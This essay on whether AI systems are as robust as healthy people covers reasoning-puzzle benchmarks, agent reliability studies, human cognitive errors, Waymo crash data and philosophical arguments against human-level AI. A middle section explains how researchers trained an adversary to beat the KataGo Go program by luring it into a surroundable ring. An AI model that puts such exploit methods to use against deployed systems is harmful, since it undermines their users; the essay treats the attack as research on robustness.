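Later results on pure logic are also favourable, although a right answer did not prove that the model had reasoned correctly. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 256 syllogisms, each written in four forms, including ordinary words and long strings of random symbols. With ordinary words, GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 99.6% and the smaller GPT-5-nano on 97.7%, but GPT-5 gave a wrong explanation for 16 of its correct verdicts and GPT-5-nano for 90. GPT-5 reached 100% only with the random symbols, and about a tenth of those correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation.

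### Puzzles that get longer

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes $2^N-1$ moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length but leaves the rules unchanged. Someone who understands the method should be able to solve a larger stack the same way, with more patience.

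The models did well on small stacks, but their performance fell sharply at about seven or eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up, reports that beyond that point they broke rules, repeated positions and produced invalid sequences of moves. The models also wrote out less reasoning on puzzles that were too hard for them, although they had room to write more.

One of several objections to the Apple experiment was that some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model could only fail them. That is a serious flaw in the experiment, but it doesn't affect the Hanoi result, because a Hanoi puzzle of any size has a solution, as *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) points out.

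Another objection was that the models ran out of room, since a long list of moves takes many tokens. Apple's researchers showed that the first wrong move typically came well before the output limit. It came at about move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. But even a small chance of error at each move could cause a steep drop in accuracy on longer puzzles, so the collapse alone doesn't show that the models failed to understand the method.

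The most interesting objection came from *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle instead of a list of moves. For 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models wrote correct programs with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. The tests were preliminary, and a Tower of Hanoi program is a standard exercise that was surely in the models' training data. Still, a model that writes a working program has the method in some usable form, though these models could not carry out hundreds of steps themselves without a mistake.

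That lack matters less when an agent can hand the work to a program, as a sensible person would with 32,767 moves, than when the steps involve judgement and no program can do them.

Newer models still fail abruptly as puzzles get harder. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that most open models, whose weights anyone can download, handled Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely at six or more. Models scored 80–90% on 4×4 Sudoku grids but below 10% on 9×9 grids. GPT-5 scored about 72% on the benchmark's hard set, against 59% for the best open model. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine families of puzzles, and still reports a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi once the solution is longer than a model can keep track of. These models are older than the current leaders, but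 the results suggest that better models can solve harder puzzles before they collapse, but still collapse eventually.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

Go provides the clearest case of a system that is both superhuman and brittle. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than the best people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program that researchers trained specifically to beat KataGo. It learned to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring, and KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late for the ring to escape.

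More computing during the game did not reliably prevent the mistake. The attack could still beat KataGo when the program ran up to ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The weakness was therefore not limited to one program or one sequence of moves.

KataGo's developer then added positions from such games to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the repaired versions. After more training, the attackers won 65% of games against the version of December 2023. The developer added positions from the new attacks, but a further attack using a larger ring won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even though KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. Another attack got KataGo to give away two stones. The repairs lowered the attackers'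 win rates and made attacks harder to find, but training on the known failures did not fix KataGo's general weakness with rings.

These results show that a system can be superhuman on the cases it normally meets and still fail badly on rare ones. Brittleness therefore does not rule out superhuman ability, though the robustness objection tends to treat the two as incompatible. The attackers could also practise against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, an advantage people seldom have in ordinary life. The result is strong evidence about how a system performs against a determined opponent, but much weaker evidence about how it performs on a research task, where nobody is searching for its blind spots.

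### Agents doing the same job twice

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran the widest recent test of how AI agents handle ordinary variation rather than deliberate attacks. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks in which an earlier check had found no errors. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Each agent attempted each task five times with the same wording and also attempted five paraphrases of it. In other runs, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the names and formats of the data that the tools returned.

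Most agents coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a new format. They were less reliable when the researchers reworded the instructions, and on GAIA the rewording sharply reduced several models' accuracy. This pattern is odd by human standards. A plausible explanation is that slightly misreading a request on the open web can send the agent into a different search, and every later step builds on that search. At the airline desk, a slightly misread request still leads to one of a few permitted actions.

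The researchers' main conclusion is that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, their average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists a reliability of 0.69 for the least accurate agent, which solves 16.7% of tasks, and 0.85 for the most accurate, which solves 80.0%. Measured as the shortfall from perfect reliability, however, the difference is larger. The shortfall halves between those two agents, from 0.31 to 0.15, while the failure rate falls from about 83% to 20%. Reliability did improve more slowly than accuracy, but halving the shortfall is more than the small improvement the researchers describe.

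The separate measures are more informative than the average. The airline-task figures below come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its companion page for GPT-5.5.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |

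The first four rows improved substantially, and the last barely changed. All the figures are rough because there were only 26 tasks. Princeton also lists an entry for GPT-5.2 at a medium reasoning setting, so part of the improvement may come from longer reasoning rather than the newer model.

An agent can get a perfect score for robustness to rewording without solving the same tasks in every wording. The score is average accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1, so an agent could fail different tasks in each paraphrase and still score 1. Similarly, the model in the earlier example could average 95% in every wording and have a worst-case accuracy of 60%. Worst-case accuracy over the five paraphrases, meaning the share of tasks the agent solves in all five, would show whether this is happening.

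Outcome consistency gives a partial answer, since it measures whether an agent succeeds and fails on the same tasks in identical runs. If GPT-5.5 had the same 79.5% chance of success on every task, its consistency score over five runs would be about 0.48. Its actual score is 0.829, so it mostly fails the same tasks each time, which makes its failures easier to find. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives 0.23, and the actual score is 0.795. Higher accuracy makes a high consistency score easier to reach, so the small rise between the two models is not good evidence of steadier behaviour. Princeton corrected the measure after the first version of the study, because the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results and so made agents look more erratic than they were.

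Results on the open-ended GAIA tasks are worse. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* page gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 at the airline desk, a measure that also covers the agent's sequence of actions and use of resources. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Calibration, the ability to estimate how often they fail, improved on GAIA. Discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are wrong, did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Discrimination is more valuable to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because it helps a person know which answers to check.

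Size and reasoning training help with some of these failures more than others. Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust than smaller ones, but the smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Reasoning models were more reliable overall, but did not improve significantly in consistency at the airline desk or in predictability on GAIA. Studies disagree somewhat about sensitivity to wording. Długosz and colleagues cite research, some of it from 2026, in which sensitivity to trivial formatting did not depend on a model's size, while Rabanser and colleagues find that the newest models usually handle paraphrases somewhat better. Both findings may be right, because changing a separator and rephrasing a request are different tests.

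A model that solves everything is automatically consistent, so one could object that reliability needs no separate study. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are nowhere near it. They are right about current agents, but the objection matters for forecasts. If accuracy on a kind of work rises to 99%, outcome consistency will be at least about 0.96, even if developers do no separate work on consistency. We don't yet know whether accuracy on messy, open-ended work will rise that far.

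The study has limits that could bias its results in either direction. It covers two benchmarks and uses one agent program for each, and other programs might do better. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off randomness in its choice of tokens, which probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a stray file or copies on the web, and they blocked access to both before publishing the final results.

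### Proposed causes

Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred from brittle behaviour that models do not really reason. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this kind of argument the robustness strategy. It holds that a model with an ability should succeed on every task for which that ability is enough, so a model that fails some of those tasks probably lacks the ability. They reply that failures can have other causes. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because of how it receives the word, not because it reasons poorly. The word may arrive as a few tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never sees the separate letters.

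The reply is sound, but it is less useful in a debate about takeoff than in a debate about minds. An airline that pays the wrong refund loses the same amount whether its agent lacked the ability to get it right or had the ability and didn't use it. The cause matters mainly because it affects how hard the failure will be to fix.

Shortcut learning is the most common explanation. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on nearly all the training cases but isn't the rule the task calls for. Once a shortcut has removed most of a network's training errors, few errors remain to push the network towards the proper rule. In school word problems, almost every number is needed for the answer, so using every number works well until a problem includes an irrelevant one, such as the number of kiwis that are small. Mirzadeh and colleagues also saw models respond to the word "discount" by multiplying,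 whatever the context.

An old riddle shows the same thing without arithmetic. A father dies in a car crash, his injured son is taken to hospital, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models kept giving this answer even when people changed the riddle so that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. The models followed the familiar pattern instead of the changed wording.

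This example also fits a second explanation, that performance depends on how often a pattern appeared in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that models do better on material that appeared more often in their training data. Długosz and colleagues' finding that models have trouble with larger numbers is consistent with this, because larger numbers are rarer in text. But models also tend to split larger numbers into more tokens, which could also contribute to the trouble. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because a shortcut only helps if the pattern behind it is common.

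Both suggest the same remedy, more training on varied cases, and that may be why newer models handle rewording better. It would not help much against an opponent like KataGo's, who searches for whatever the training left out. A lack of varied training also doesn't explain why an agent succeeds one day and fails the next with the same instructions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more possible routes to a solution. Even with random token selection switched off, small rounding differences in the hardware can change one token, and the agent then continues from different text.

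The last proposed cause is that most systems stop learning once they are in use, so their mistakes don't change the network. Developers can give an agent a file of notes on its past errors, but the model must then apply the notes correctly, and in 2024 some models couldn't ignore an irrelevant statement even when shown eight solved versions of the same problem. A person who had lost to the ring would probably watch for it in the next game, but KataGo had no notes and stayed just as vulnerable until its developer retrained it.

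## How robust the healthy human mind is

The sceptic's second premise compares machines with people, so it depends partly on how robust people are. Psychologists have spent decades changing the wording of questions, the content of puzzles and the pixels of pictures, and healthy adults fail many of these tests. Yet people are very dependable at everyday work. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that human drivers in and around four American cities had about one police-reported crash per 246,000 miles on non-freeway roads between 2021 and 2024. People make plenty of small mistakes, but they catch most of them before they cause harm.

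### What keeps a healthy mind steady

Some irrelevant changes never reach conscious thought. A sheet of white paper in deep shade can reflect less light than a lump of coal in bright sun, but the paper still looks white and the coal black, because the visual system compares each surface with its surroundings. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. Another example is that a friend who walks away doesn't seem to shrink. In their first year, infants learn the related fact that an object still exists after it disappears from view.

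People also notice many of their own errors, sometimes without knowing it. The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) asked skilled typists to use a computer that secretly corrected some of their typos and inserted errors they hadn't made. The typists mostly took the blame for the inserted errors and the credit for the corrected words, but their fingers slowed down only after real mistakes. They were therefore making at least two checks, one on the finished word and one on the movements that produced it.

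A healthy adult keeps learning throughout life, often from a single event, and new knowledge rarely erases the old. Someone who learns Spanish at fifty still knows how to drive. An artificial network, by contrast, can lose most of one skill when it is trained on another. According to one influential theory, the brain avoids this because the hippocampus records new events quickly, while the cortex absorbs them slowly as the brain replays them among older memories.

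People also correct their mistakes using feedback from their surroundings. Someone reaching for a cup adjusts the path of their hand on the way, and a cook tastes the soup to check the salt. Other people catch some of the remaining mistakes, as when a colleague asks whether you really meant Tuesday, but they can also spread mistakes. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people who heard a whole group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line went along with it about a third of the time.

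Many of these supports are outside a person's head or take time to work. A test that gives one person a single question to answer alone removes them, so it measures something narrower than how dependable that person is at work. The same is true of a test that doesn't let a model use its tools.

### Where healthy people fail

Simons and Chabris (1999) showed people a video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit, or in some versions a woman with an umbrella, walked through the players. Of 192 viewers, 46% did not notice the intruder. This is inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view while attending to something else. It is partly a side effect of ignoring what doesn't matter. When o1-mini subtracted the small kiwis in the word problem described earlier, it made the opposite mistake and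 used information it should have ignored.

The best-known human failure in logic is on the Wason selection task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Typically about one person in ten gets this right, and many choose E and 4.

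Changing the subject matter can greatly improve people's performance. Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) gave students in Florida the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, with cards for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. About three quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Working in groups also helps. When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the abstract version to small groups, about three quarters of the groups solved it, compared with 9% of people working alone.

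People are sensitive to wording too. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the safe programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When they said that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome, only 22% did. This 50-point swing from a paraphrase is larger than most that researchers report for language models. However, neither choice was incorrect, so the result shows unstable preferences rather than lost competence.

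Small image changes that fool classifiers, once a favourite example of a purely mechanical weakness, can also influence people's judgements. A tiny change to the pixels can make an image classifier label a cat as a dog, while people see nothing odd. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) made changes that fooled several classifiers at once, then showed the pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes pushed people's answers in the same direction. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed two altered copies of a picture side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. The effect on people is slight, though, while the same kind of change can completely defeat a classifier.

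Losing sleep makes people less attentive and less able to notice the decline. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited volunteers to six hours or less in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, their lapses of attention were as bad as after one or two nights without any sleep, but they reported feeling only slightly sleepy. Many working adults sleep about this much, so the sceptic is comparing machines with an idealised, fully rested adult.

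For ordinary work, the most useful figures come from human reliability engineering, which estimates how often trained staff make mistakes in places such as nuclear plants. HEART, a method developed by the British engineer Jeremy Williams in the 1980s, assigns a 2% chance of error to a routine, well-practised task done quickly, 9% to a fairly simple task done with little attention, and 0.04% to a completely familiar task done by a motivated expert with time to correct mistakes. Analysts then raise these starting figures for bad conditions, by up to eleven times if time is short. These are rough planning values, but the fifty-fold difference between 2% and 0.04% suggests that much of human reliability comes from practice and a chance to check. If a worker slips on 2% of steps but catches nine slips in ten, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error.

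### Delusions and confident false output

A delusion is a belief held firmly against overwhelming evidence. People with the Capgras delusion, for instance, insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative. Delusions are common in psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality, and also follow some brain injuries.

The two-factor account holds that a delusion needs two separate faults. The first is an abnormal experience that suggests the idea. For example, a man recognises his wife's face but doesn't get the usual emotional response, which suggests to him that she is an impostor. The second is a fault in the way he tests beliefs, which keeps him from rejecting the idea. The main evidence for the second fault is that some people with frontal brain damage also lack the emotional response to familiar faces, yet never come to believe that the people they know are impostors.

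The predictive account tries to explain delusions with one mechanism. On this account, the brain predicts its sensory input and, when a prediction fails, revises its beliefs more if the signal seems reliable. If it gives meaningless signals too much weight, coincidences start to feel important, and the delusion is an attempt to explain them. The account explains well how strange beliefs begin. It has more difficulty explaining why a belief that grew out of oversensitivity to evidence should then resist evidence, although its defenders have proposed answers.

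Language models also produce fluent, confident falsehoods, such as references to books that nobody wrote. These are much less stable than delusions, although both factors in the two-factor account have a rough parallel in a model. Training on text gives the model a supply of plausible falsehoods, and a model that answers from its weights alone has no outside source to check them against. But a delusion persists and is often confined to one theme, and the person may reason normally about everything else. A model's false reference often changes when somebody asks again. The model may also withdraw the reference as soon as a user objects, and then withdraw a true statement just as readily.

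Comparing the predictive account of the brain to a language model rests on little more than the shared word "prediction". The brain constantly receives sights and sounds that can contradict its predictions. When a language model in use predicts a token, that token becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. Information from the world can contradict the prediction only if a tool or a person supplies it.

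Healthy people provide a better parallel. In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott experiment, people study a list of related words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". As Grzankowski and colleagues note, they often report confidently afterwards that "sleep" was on the list when it wasn't. Nobody concludes from this that people have no real memory. The usual explanation is that each word activates its associates in memory, and a plausible but false reference might arise in a model in a similar way.

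So a model's confident false output resembles a delusion mostly in appearance. The resemblance is closer in a long agent run, where an early misreading stays in the text and the model may interpret each later result in light of it. Even then, correcting the error is much easier than treating psychosis, because someone can delete the misreading or start a new run.

### Rules for a fair comparison

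In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that many reported differences between people and machines come from unequal tests. He drew on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system's knowledge would allow it to do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A tired person who misreads a sum still has the competence to add. Firestone advised giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or designing a suitable version of the task for each.

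A fair comparison between people and classifiers gives both equal time and equal instructions. Elsayed and colleagues gave people only a glimpse of each image, because the classifiers they tested also processed each image in a single quick pass. Instructions usually differ, because a classifier must pick a label from a fixed list even when the picture looks like static, whereas people can usually say that they see nothing. Zhou and Firestone (2019) put people in the classifier's position by asking them to guess which label it had chosen for such pictures. People guessed well above chance, so the classifier's labels were less strange than they had seemed.

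Giving people and machines equal tools matters just as much, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra showed. The same caution applies to the Tower of Hanoi results, because few people could recite 1,023 moves without a mistake, but many could make them with real disks in front of them.

People and models are harder to compare on repeated tests. A tester can ask a model the same question ten times, each time with no trace of the earlier attempts. People remember, so Tversky and Kahneman had to give each wording to a different group. Their method shows how much a group's answers shift, but not how often one person would contradict herself. We therefore have few human figures to compare with a model's worst-case accuracy or outcome consistency.

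Finally, how robust people seem depends on which people are tested. An average adult, a trained professional and a rested professional with a colleague checking the work will perform differently. The sceptic usually has the last of these in mind, while most psychology experiments test undergraduates working alone.

### The Robustness Strategy applied to people

The Robustness Strategy infers from unstable performance that an ability is missing, an inference familiar from teaching. In an example from Grzankowski and colleagues, a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests that other instructors set. The tutor reasonably wonders whether she memorised the answers. The failures should lower the tutor's confidence that she can do arithmetic, because that ability is no longer the best explanation of her successes, though they don't prove that she can't.

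The same reasoning applies to one of Griggs and Cox's students, who solves the beer version of the Wason task but fails the vowel version, although the same logic is enough for both. We should therefore become less confident that he can reason with "if".

Some psychologists accept something close to this, and think people reason about permission, or about catching cheats, with methods that don't carry over to arbitrary cards. Others say the two versions are different tasks, because the beer version asks who is breaking a rule and the vowel version asks whether a rule is true. A defender of language models can use either view. If the first is right, human logic also depends on content, so this dependence doesn't separate machines from people. The second implies that changing the content can change the task, so a tester has to show that an altered problem is still the same problem. That would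 be hard to show for some of the GSM-Symbolic questions with irrelevant statements, such as the one about inflation.

Children make a mistake similar to the one in the kiwi problem. Around 1980, French researchers asked primary-school pupils a question along these lines: a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? More than three quarters of the pupils calculated an age from the numbers. Many adults answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although in the story it was Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. They suggest that models have trouble with the surgeon riddle for the same reason, because a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly. They allow that people may be less vulnerable to that riddle.

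They also point out that a tester who wants to rule out memorised answers has to use new problems, and it isn't clear how new is new enough. Changing the names in a story may leave the problem essentially unchanged, while changing everything may make it harder. Prior exposure also greatly affects how people do on such tests, so it would be unfair to require a machine to succeed without it. They add that somebody has to decide which human features are part of an ability. For example, people usually feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it would be odd to say that a system has no beliefs just because it lacks that discomfort.

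The Robustness Strategy is still a sound rule for adjusting confidence, and the tutor is right to worry about her student. The inference is stronger when failures are frequent, appear in many versions of the task, and persist after the tester allows more time and explains the question. People do better on that last point. Discussion corrects the Wason error in most groups, whereas solved examples did not stop some models in 2024 from using irrelevant numbers. This is good evidence that those models lacked a particular skill. It doesn't show that machines in general can't reason, because the same argument would show that people can't reason either.

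### Driverless cars against human drivers

Driving is a useful test outside the laboratory because drivers keep meeting situations that nobody planned. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, have published a detailed comparison of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with human drivers. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now includes data up to June 2026. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, and both sets exclude freeways.

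| Source and period | Driverless miles | Kind of crash | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | With injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | With injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | With serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

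The crashes are hard to compare because companies had to report even scrapes to the federal government, while people leave around half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicate reports, read the descriptions of the 736 remaining crashes at all companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that 22% were serious enough, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. The judgement is subjective and 64 is a small number, but the reduction is between 60% and 75% after allowing for statistical error. Waymo's cars hit another car from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and other cars hit them from behind 40% less often.

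Waymo has an interest in its own figures, and its choices affect them. It raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The choice of streets matters even more. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the parts of the city where the cars go most, and gets a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and got 1.27. The reduction in injury crashes there is still large by both methods, about 90% by Waymo's and 76% by IIHS's.

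Waymo also helped produce a study of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, and includes every company that files federal reports. Its results are consistent with earlier Waymo studies, which found large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

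These results have several limits. About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury, though that can't explain the drop in crashes of all kinds. Deaths are too rare to compare. At the human rate in the IIHS data, cars covering 271.3 million miles would be in about six fatal crashes, and Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a firm conclusion. The results also don't cover other companies, which don't publish their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). And the cars can ask a remote human for information in confusing situations, so the comparison is between a person alone and a machine with some human help.

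For the robustness debate, the most important limitation of the comparison is that the human crash figures include drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. The sceptic's healthy driver is sober, rested and attentive, and nobody has a reliable crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If impaired drivers accounted for a negligible share of the miles, they would need to account for about 68% of the crashes for the remaining drivers to match Waymo's crash rate. That seems too much for alcohol and fatigue alone. It is more plausible if every moment of inattention counts as impairment, but that definition excludes ordinary human error from the comparison.

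The same cars also fail in ways that most sober adults would not. The American road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026 because some had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that schools in Austin documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a pupil was crossing. Most of the incidents that prompted the inquiry happened after Waymo said it had installed a fix in every affected car. Waymo says it has improved the software further and has received no citations since March.

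Ten days later Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It filed one because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May to fix problems at construction sites, according to an Arizona news report, *Data*. In November, California banned its cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a traffic officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there.

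These failures barely show up in crash rates. The closed-lane incidents happened on freeways, which the comparisons leave out, and nobody reported a collision or injury from them. Crash rates also miss the danger of passing a school bus when no one gets hurt. Still, like KataGo, the cars can be brittle in rare situations and do better than people overall, because they make fewer of the common mistakes. This weakens the sceptic's first premise, that general work needs robustness, if robustness means handling every situation a healthy person could. The sceptic can fairly reply that Waymo gets these results in chosen cities, with remote help, and after many years of work. The project began at Google in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

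## Whether machines could ever be as robust

The gap in robustness between machines and healthy people might be permanent, might last until somebody replaces present methods, or might already be closing. Anyone who thinks it is permanent has to explain why no machine could be as robust as a brain, since a brain is also a physical system.

### The brain as an existence proof

Chalmers gave two arguments in 2010 that machines could reach human-level intelligence. The first is that the brain is a machine, since its parts follow physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, copying its workings closely enough that the copy behaves as the brain does. Such a copy would have human-level intelligence. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, can probably produce it too.

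These arguments make it likely that a machine as robust as a person is possible. They don't show that a language model could be one, or that anybody will build one this century. Emulation in particular may take a very long time. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, and nobody has yet fully reproduced the worm's behaviour in software.

### Dreyfus on know-how and relevance

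The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case against human-level AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People act sensibly because they have a vast background of know-how, which comes from having a body and growing up in a culture.
2. This know-how is not a collection of facts, so nobody can write it down as one.
3. A computer has only explicit facts and rules.
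4. It therefore can't tell which facts matter in a given situation. A rule for picking the relevant facts would need another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor later raised a related difficulty, the frame problem. When something changes, a reasoner must work out which of its beliefs to revise without checking them all. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that the general problem is computationally intractable, but that Fodor doesn't claim people always solve it exactly. They clearly don't, since the French pupils who worked out a captain's age from his sheep and goats misjudged what was relevant.

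Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, which followed hand-written rules. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future", and the rule-based approach never came close to that. But the premise that a computer has only explicit facts and rules is false for neural networks, which learn much of what they can do from examples that nobody has turned into rules. Dreyfus himself allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols. If it is, engineers could build a system of that kind, as Chalmers replied.

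Dreyfus later doubted that networks would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and bodies. This version of the objection is harder to dismiss, and a fair test of it is whether models can solve word problems that contain irrelevant statements. Neither OpenAI's o1-preview nor GPT-4o had a body, but o1-preview did much better on these problems.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

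In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in this system". If the system could prove the sentence, the sentence would be false and the system would be inconsistent. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

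In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine is equal to a human mind. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which argues against him, quotes his premise that a machine must be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". Lucas reasoned that for any such machine, there is a sentence that it can't prove but that a person can see to be true.

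But a person can see that the sentence is true only if she knows that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a program as complicated as a mind. She can prove only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. People also misjudge consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction.

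The physicist Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no ordinary computer can simulate, probably a quantum one. Chalmers replied that if the brain uses such a process, people could build an artificial system that uses it too.

Even if Lucas were right, it would matter little for robustness, because no airline agent or AI researcher has to assert its own Gödel sentence. A newer argument from the same family of theorems also matters little for robustness. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) claims that no system can be guaranteed to be robust across all distributions of tasks, and that no program can certify general intelligence in every case, including its own. People have no such guarantee or certificate either. The paper also claims to rule out self-improvement that depends on this kind of certification,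 but a company can test whether its new model is better.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. As Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But they argue that the brain is a complex system, whose behaviour depends on its history and surroundings and never settles into a fixed pattern, and that nobody can model such systems well enough.

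Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the last step on ergodicity. A process $X(t)$ is ergodic if its average over a long time in a single case equals its average over all cases:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt=E[X]$$

They borrow an example of a process that fails this condition from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, because $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 130 times the starting sum, while the typical gambler has about 0.5% of hers left.

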